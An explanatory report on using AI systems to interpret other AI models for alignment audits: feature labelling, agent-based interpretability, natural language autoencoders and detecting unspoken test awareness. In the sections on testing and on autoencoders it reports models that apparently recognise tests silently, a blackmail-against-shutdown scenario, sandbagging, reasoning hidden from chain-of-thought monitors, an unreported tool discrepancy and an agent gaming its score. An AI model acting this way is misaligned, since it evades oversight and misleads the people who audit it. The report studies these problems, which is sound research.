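# Relying on AI-automated interpretability to verify the alignment of AI systems

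## What is being verified, and why would AI do the interpreting?

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to explain what happens inside other AI systems. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network: people should be able to use what they know of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

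Large language models have far too many parts for people to meet that standard by hand, so researchers have passed much of the labelling and testing to language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one language model puts another's internal numbers into words. Before deploying Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the method in its alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has harmful goals or tendencies. Such tools have found real faults, but it is much less clear whether they could ever show that a model has none.

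### The parts inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that recalculate them. It then produces a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

A neuron is a single unit in one of the layers, and it produces one number, its activation, for each token. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Its activation might be 0 on the word "cat" and 7 on the period that follows. These numbers don't show what the neuron does, since it could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things.

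Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons (directions in the space of activations) that occur for a recognisable kind of input. In 2024 Anthropic reported a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it is mentioned in English, Japanese or Greek or shown in a photograph. When researchers amplified the feature and asked the model about its physical form, its reply was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

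The tool that found this feature was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind the bridge example, approximate the activations x at a given token as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

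‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises activity in the dictionary, which pushes most of the f values to zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this second penalty. The largest dictionary in the paper had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on any given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

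This process gives each feature a number but no name. People or AI systems name it afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name can mislead. The post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves report that the feature also activates, more weakly, on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

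A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces this answer through an internal step that represents Texas. Another well-studied circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, this circuit consists of 18 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists these heads in six groups with different jobs.

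Researchers test whether a component does what its label suggests by changing it and observing the output. This is a causal intervention, and the most common kind is activation patching. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and stores the activations of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "the capital of France is", overwrites the same component's activations with the stored values, and checks whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, the component carries information about which country is in question. The test does not detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

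### Why testing behaviour may not be enough

In this report, a model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend and has no harmful goals or tendencies of its own. Verifying alignment means producing evidence of this that is good enough to act on. The obvious way to get this evidence is to put the model in situations where it could do harm and see what it does.

A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test will pass the test. Sharkey and colleagues name several forms of this problem, including sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on evaluations. Anthropic found signs of something similar in a simulation where Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and learns a secret it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs Claude declined to use blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested, but the text that the interpreting model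 produced from Claude's activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Signs that Claude suspected a test appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

These figures come from an AI interpreter, the kind of instrument whose reliability is in question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) acknowledges that they cannot be checked against ground truth, because nobody can observe what a model believes. The researchers instead tested whether the measure moved as it should, and it did fall when they rewrote the test inputs to look more realistic. The general point also has plainer support, since recent Claude models sometimes write in their visible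 reasoning that a scenario is probably a test.

That visible reasoning, known as the chain of thought, is a useful source of evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought along with its actions and final outputs works far better than watching the actions and outputs alone. But a model does not have to write down everything it computes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several AI companies, warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile, and there are now signs that it is. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post on Anthropic's turn towards near-term safety work, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The post adds that OpenAI has reported that the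 chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three claims of different strength

Looking inside a model can support quite different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that a tool found a problem, and one confirmed case is enough to support it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the interpreter's text suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Following that lead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. This result would hold even if the interpreter were wrong about much else, because the researchers could check the data directly.

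Claiming that a tool would probably find a problem if there were one is a bigger step, because it requires a detection rate measured on models with known flaws. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation and set automated auditors to uncover it. Those equipped with the new method succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, against less than 3% for those without it. This is progress, but a clean result from such an audit is only weak evidence that the model has no such flaw. If the chance of a flaw was 10% before the audit, and the tool detects it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8.6%. With a detection rate of 90%, it would fall to about 1.1%. Both figures also assume that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and Anthropic calls its test a toy model of misalignment.

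Claiming that there is no problem requires still more evidence, because the claim depends on everything the tool did not examine. Sharkey and colleagues say that "enumerative safety", which aims to base safety claims on an inventory of a model's parts, might require understanding the entire model. Current inventories are far from complete. Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet but described them as a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. It estimated that finding a full set with the same technique would take vastly more computation than training the model had.

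Even a full inventory of a model's features would need careful interpretation. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Any model trained on a large body of human writing will probably represent deception somewhere. An auditor would have to establish what the model uses that representation for, which requires studying circuits as well as features.

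### The arithmetic of doing it by hand

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read a feature's strongest examples, guess a label and test it on a few more texts. Labeling a dictionary of one million features would then take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 93 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

A rich company could afford that once. But the million-feature dictionary is the smallest of three that Templeton and colleagues trained, all for a single layer of one model. In the largest, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Labelling only the rest would take about 1,100 person-years. Labelling a million features for each layer of a fifty-layer model would take more than 4,600 person-years, and the work would start again with the next model. These figures don't include the time needed to understand circuits. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a person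 needed a few hours to understand the circuits its tools revealed on a prompt of only tens of words.

Language models can label features cheaply. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), they explained and scored 540 features of a small open model for about $50, with $5 spent on writing the explanations and $45 on scoring them. At that rate, a million features would cost around $93,000, or about $1,000 for each person-year of labour saved.

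### The chain of trust

The method behind those prices goes back to May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4, then the company's newest model, write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that according to GPT-4 they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. A follow-up that September, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested whether each neuron was active on all the text that fit its explanation and on no other text. It found high error rates even among the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in.

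Those results are now dated, but the division of labour is still in use. A company might want to know whether its new model, the subject model, tends to deceive people. An interpreter reads the texts on which one of the subject model's features is active and labels the feature "insincere praise". A scorer, usually another language model, uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in fresh text, and grades the label by how often those predictions are right. A human reviewer reads a few hundred of the million labels. Someone then judges whether the model tends to deceive people.

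Each step in this chain relies on the one before it, with little independent checking. The interpreter and the scorer may be the same model, as they were in 2023, and so may well make the same mistakes. The reviewer sees a tiny sample, through the interpreter's descriptions. The scorer also grades claims about when a feature is active, while the verdict is about what the model would do. OpenAI acknowledged part of this gap at the outset, noting that an explanation that merely describes a correlation can score well and still fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

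Newer methods have changed the chain. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes agents at MIT that design their own experiments on a component and revise their hypotheses as results come in. Gordon also remarks that the models doing the explaining are "black boxes themselves". Anthropic's 2026 method does not use the dictionary. Its interpreter, an activation verbalizer, describes the activations directly in text, and the scorer, a second model, tries to reconstruct them from that description alone.

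## How do AI systems label features and investigate components?

Most automated labels still come from a single request to a language model. Newer systems let the language model test its label on the model being studied and revise it. This catches some mistakes but takes more compute, and the measured gains are less reliable than they appear.

### Labelling in one shot

In the one-shot method, a program runs the subject model over a large body of text and records how active the feature is on every token. It then picks a handful of passages, marks the tokens where the feature was active, and asks the interpreter for a sentence on what the marked passages have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual selection as mostly the strongest examples, with some weaker ones.

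Suppose a feature has the activations below. The feature and its numbers are invented.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| "Best before 12 March" | 9.4 |
| "The yoghurt expired on Tuesday" | 9.1 |
| "Check the use-by date on the chicken" | 8.8 |
| "Her visa runs out in June" | 3.6 |
| "The offer ends at midnight" | 3.1 |
| "The yoghurt arrived on Tuesday" | 0 |

An interpreter given only the strongest examples will probably label the feature "expiry dates on food". That label fits those examples, but the feature also responds, less strongly, to visas and special offers expiring. A better label would be "the point after which something is no longer valid".

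The mistake can be large even when the label looks excellent. Suppose the feature is active on 10,000 tokens in the sample. The text is about food for 190 of the 200 tokens with the strongest activations, but for only 1,500 of the other 9,800. The label then fits 95% of the strongest cases and about 17% of all cases.

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied automated labelling in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, found this pattern in real features too. The strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. They checked one-shot labels for 50 features of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Three were unclear or long-winded. The remaining two were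 wrong. For example, the interpreter had labelled one feature "short substrings" when it responded to tokens ending in "u".

Labels can also be far too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature with the one-shot label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". When a language model wrote a text to fit that label, the feature's activation was 0. A text about the core library of the programming language Dart produced an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's highest recorded value of 80.6.

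One-shot labelling is still used because it is cheap and works well on simple patterns. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an October paper on a model design in which few neurons are active at once, applied it to 100 random neurons. GPT-4o mini described each neuron's strongest examples, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active or silent on each of 20 new texts, with an average accuracy of about 87%. But the test sampled active texts in proportion to activation strength, which favoured strong examples, and the invented food label would do well on such a test.

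### Letting the interpreter run experiments

A one-shot interpreter cannot tell which label is right if several fit the examples it was given, but an agent can test them by writing new texts for which the labels predict different results.

For the invented feature, an agent might start with three hypotheses: expiry dates on food, dates of any kind, and the end of something's validity. It runs "The yoghurt expires on Tuesday" and "The yoghurt arrives on Tuesday" through the subject model. The feature is active only on the first sentence, so a date alone doesn't activate it. The agent then tries "Her visa expires in June" and "Her visa arrives in June". The feature is active on the first of these, so the text doesn't have to be about food. The agent drops the first two hypotheses, revises the third to mention that food produces the strongest response, and looks for texts that might contradict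 the new version.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system built around this procedure. A supervising agent passes work to two others, one that refines explanations and one that searches for features worth explaining. For each hypothesis, the refining agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched controls that should not. It runs all 24 through the subject model and grades the hypothesis on seven measures, which draw on recorded activations and language models' judgements. It then checks where the hypothesis did worst and revises it. If two quite different explanations do about equally well, the system reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things.

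In one case, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. The agent's second revision of the label ranked highest. The third did worse, and the texts that should have activated the feature activated it less than the controls did, so more rounds do not always help. For another feature, the agent never settled on one explanation, and "coding snippets and equations" and medical research terms both remained plausible.

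Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the gain by ranking each one-shot label against the labels from up to four rounds of refinement. A refined label ranked first for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the interpreter, 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini.

These win rates are less impressive than they seem, because they compare four refined labels with a single one-shot label. If all five were equally good and their grades varied independently, a refined label would come first 80% of the time by chance. The refined labels resemble one another, which lowers that benchmark (four identical labels would win only half the time). The stronger interpreters may well have made real improvements, but the win rates alone can't establish that. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first more often than the label from any single round of refinement.

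A separate test found no average gain from using an agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent tools to sample weaker activations, write test sentences and amplify features. On 27 features, its labels scored 81.6% on average, against 83.8% for one-shot labels written by the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent did correct some errors, such as a one-shot label that attributed a feature to the preposition "on" when it responded to nouns related to television. But in several runs it reached a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. In another, it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points, without running any further experiments. The scores have serious faults, so similar scores do not prove that the labels were equally good.

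Another approach is to train the interpreter on the results of such experiments. He and colleagues had an interpreter propose several labels for a feature, and another model wrote texts to fit each one. They then trained the interpreter to imitate the label whose texts produced the highest activation and to avoid a plausible label that did worse. On a test of what activates the feature, the trained interpreter's labels for one layer of Gemma 2 9B passed 77% of the time, compared with 63% for standard one-shot labels by GPT-4o mini. One-shot labels by GPT-5 also reached 77%, which suggests that a stronger interpreter can matter as much as a feedback loop. On a test of the feature's effects on the output, the trained interpreter did better than GPT-5, with 71% compared with 63%.

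The extra work is affordable. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's test with GPT-4o mini, refining a label took 13 model calls and cost $0.0061, about 34 times as much as a one-shot label. Refining labels for a million features would cost around $6,100 at that price, or about $124,000 at the estimated price for GPT-5.4. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost much more, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

### Searching for features worth explaining

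An auditor with millions of features also has to decide which ones to examine. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, the search agent compares groups of prompts, such as French and Japanese text, or dangerous and harmless requests. It records every feature's activation on every prompt and clusters prompts with similar activations. It then uses statistical tests to find features that are much more active on one group than on the rest. A language model screens these candidates and rejects most of them. It kept 6 of 3,394 for Semitic languages and 30 of 753 for Germanic languages.

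The researchers also ran the search on a small model in which most connections between neurons are zero. People had already identified four neurons in this model that help close quotation marks in Python code, which took them about one researcher-day. The agent found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it did not stand out when the agent compared prompts containing single quotation marks with prompts containing double ones.

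The search can find a feature that separates two groups of prompts, but somebody has to think of the groups first. This is a serious limitation for alignment work, because an auditor who does not suspect a particular flaw has no obvious pair of groups to compare.

### Neurons or dictionary features?

The same methods can label features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the model's own neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons seemed too muddled to label in a sentence. In late 2026, several groups argued that this view of neurons was too pessimistic.

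Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, had agents experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. A neuron's description may have to cover several "modes", which are groups of occasions on which the neuron does the same job in the surrounding circuit. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The descriptions then faced four tests:

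- In detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Mode classification concerns telling a neuron's different modes apart. The paper's abstract gives figures only for the other tests.
- In simulation, a judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off makes the subject model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This result covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active.
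- In input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text. The text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these for verification, because it checks whether the description can replace the neuron while the model is running. Detection against random text is a much easier test. The description "expiry dates on food" would usually distinguish a passage about old yoghurt from a random one, even though it wrongly excludes visas. Input synthesis shows that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but it provides little evidence about weaker activity.

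The dispute over neurons is mainly about how much their weaker activity matters. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero among the neurons they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, their colleague Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of another Qwen model that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how much of the weaker activity is counted. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

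*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for the general idea. It found that neurons provide as sparse a basis as SAE features, so tracing a behaviour through neurons need not involve many more parts. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, and tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss.

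The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number overall, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a good short description, explaining how a large model produced one word could require hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

The choice of texts also matters, because a description that works on ordinary text may not hold for unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks how the descriptions would fare on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Alignment audits deal largely with inputs like these.

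For verification, the main advantage of neurons is that they are parts of the subject model, whereas an SAE only approximates the model's activations. Even a perfect label for an SAE feature doesn't show what the approximation has lost. Labelling neurons avoids this source of error, but the labels can still be wrong, and a neuron with several functions needs a longer description than a feature with one. *NeuronScope* (2026) handles such neurons by having agents split a neuron's description into separate conditions and refine each one using recorded activations.

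### What activates a feature and what the feature does

So far, most of these labels have described a feature's input side, the texts that activate it. A feature also has an output side, its effect on what the model writes, and the two can be quite different.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and that pushes the model's output towards the concept of war. This combination suggests that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Labelling it "business competition" would miss its effect on the output, while labelling it "war" would wrongly suggest that it responds to battles.

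There are two quick ways to get an output-side label. One uses the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If v is the feature's direction and W is that matrix, the calculation is

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step and w holds one score per token. An interpreter reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores and writes a label. The other way is to amplify the feature while the model processes some random prompts, and give the interpreter a list of the tokens whose scores change most. This is a causal intervention, whereas the matrix calculation only estimates the feature's direct effect.

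The two sides also need different tests. To test a label on the input side, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and checked which set produced the higher average activation. To test the output side, they amplified the feature and, separately, two random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label.

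Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. So a label's high score for predicting when a feature is active is poor evidence that it describes how the feature affects the model's output.

Neurons can mislead in the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron's existing automated description, which covers when it is active, doesn't mention John.

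Output-side labels are also limited, because a feature's effect can depend on the prompt. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and down. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no person has checked the labels. The labels describe how a strong artificial push affects the answer to one question, which may have little to do with what the neuron does in normal use.

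To learn whether a feature related to lying makes a model lie, an auditor has to change the feature and watch the output. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran a similar test after searching for a feature related to explosives. When they suppressed the direction they found, a small Gemma model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request but still refused an unrelated one. This was a single demonstration, and by default their system does not use such interventions to rank explanations.

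Agents may neglect how features affect the model's output even when they have the tools to study it. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are best explained by their effect on the output, and they gave their agent a tool for amplifying features, partly to catch these cases. The agent rarely used it because the results did not improve its score.

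## Can a model's activations be translated into text that can be trusted?

When features are labelled one at a time, an auditor still has to work out which ones matter in a particular conversation. A natural language autoencoder instead takes the activation at one layer and one token and writes a few short passages describing what that activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

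### From activation to text and back

The autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the subject model. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one word. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from the verbalizer's description alone. It runs the description through the subject model's layers, up to the one the activation came from, and applies a learned adjustment to the numbers at the last token.

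Training makes the average error of this round trip as small as possible:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here h is an activation, z is a description that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from that description. E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

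where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

These formulas don't require the text to be readable English. If training starts from plain copies of the subject model, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from deep inside the network in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at each cut, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Opus saw the text but not the activation. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Opus's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

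During the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate Opus's guesses about what a language model might be thinking. This gives its descriptions their style, and possibly some of their content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt to Opus "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor predicts the activation from each one, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting too far from how the verbalizer wrote after the warm start helps keep the text readable. By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design and, in *Cycle consistent activation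 oracles*, compares it to translating text into another language and back.

### What a good reconstruction proves

The two models could develop a private code, in which the words mean one thing to a reader and another to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

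*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In its hypothetical example, a description claims both that the state accompanies apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents a decision to break bad news gently. The claim about vocabulary may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the reconstruction score.

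Under the loss function, two descriptions z₁ and z₂ that lead to the same reconstruction, R(z₁) = R(z₂), earn the same reward even if one is true and the other false. A false statement lowers the reward only if its wording moves the reconstruction away from the original activation.

A causal intervention is a more demanding test. When researchers replaced Claude Haiku 3.5's representation of Texas with one of California, its answer to the question about the state containing Dallas changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the original activations had not represented Texas. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses similar swaps to check the concepts that its own tool reads from activations.

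Natural language autoencoders can also be used to intervene on a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description from the couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

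A second experiment showed that the edit does more than make Claude more likely to write the new word. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

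Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the descriptions to what Claude does. But they point out that the evidence comes from Claude's output after the edit, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the state edited in the reward experiment could have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since all three could respond to the edit in the same way. An auditor can therefore treat a description as good evidence about a model's processing only after someone has tested that particular description.

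### How accurate are the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain, and the descriptions did better on them as training went on. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that autoencoders are needed.

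The descriptions also contain claims about the input text, which are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted these claims and compared them with the text. Claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers recommend reading for recurring themes.

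The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. When the researchers deleted claims one by one, deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to check single claims. False claims on a related subject mattered more to the reconstruction than irrelevant false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help the reconstructor by being close to the subject, and that true claims help more because they tend to be the closest.

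Training can reward truth directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds, then added 50 more in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also instructed the judge to ignore claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state, so the extra training did not directly reward accuracy in the claims that matter most to an alignment audit.

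Claims about a model's processing need another kind of check. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The text descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used its own answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account by showing features for numbers ending in 91 before the tool was called. These features outweighed a feature for the tool's answer.

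Here the researchers could compare two methods on a question about arithmetic. Šekrst and Geld object that this kind of corroboration is least available for things like hidden goals and beliefs, which auditors most want to find.

### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

The method's best-known finding, that Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise tests without mentioning it, is of this kind. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grader model then looked for descriptions that referred to a test or a benchmark, and flagged the whole response if it found even one.

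By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 sessions of ordinary work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

That comparison matters because the flagging rule magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, with independent errors, the rule would flag about 39% of responses. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time, but that check is too coarse to rule out a 1% error rate. The low rate of flags on ordinary work is better evidence that the grader raised few false alarms.

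Since nobody can observe Claude's beliefs, the researchers made three comparisons in which a belief that it was being tested should become more or less common:

- **Tests and real use.** Signs of awareness were more common in evaluations than in ordinary conversations and coding sessions.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to Claude's activations increased the signs of awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them.
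- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The signs of awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these comparisons show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could represent the format of a benchmark or the artificiality of a prompt. Such a state would also be more common in tests and fade when someone rewrote the prompts to look natural, but the verbalizer's description of it as a belief about being tested would be wrong.

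This objection is strong against the first and third comparisons. It is weaker against steering, because the direction came from a statement about testing rather than from the format of a benchmark, and subtracting it made the signs of awareness less common. This suggests that what the verbalizer detects in evaluations is related to the idea of a test. But a model can represent that idea without believing that it is being tested.

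Whether Claude would behave worse without the state matters more to an auditor than whether the state is a belief, which the auditor may not need to settle. Testing the state's effect on behavior requires changing it and watching what Claude does, but the three comparisons measured only how often signs of awareness appeared.

The measurements also undercounted awareness in the blackmail test, where Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated it. Sparse sampling may explain part of the gap, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's written suspicions did not mention suspicion. The percentages can therefore be used to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested.

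Misses like these are hard to avoid because each description takes around 500 tokens to write, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out where an auditor should look. In a collection of honest and lying transcripts, only about 1% to 2% of token positions produced a description relevant to the lying.

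A simple rule based on the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply, predicted well which positions were useful to read. A reading counted as a success if it found at least one relevant description. On three of the four datasets, reading only the 5% of positions that the rule ranked highest preserved at least 95.8% of the success rate from reading them all. On the fourth, the lying transcripts, it preserved only 81%.

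### Asking questions with activation oracles

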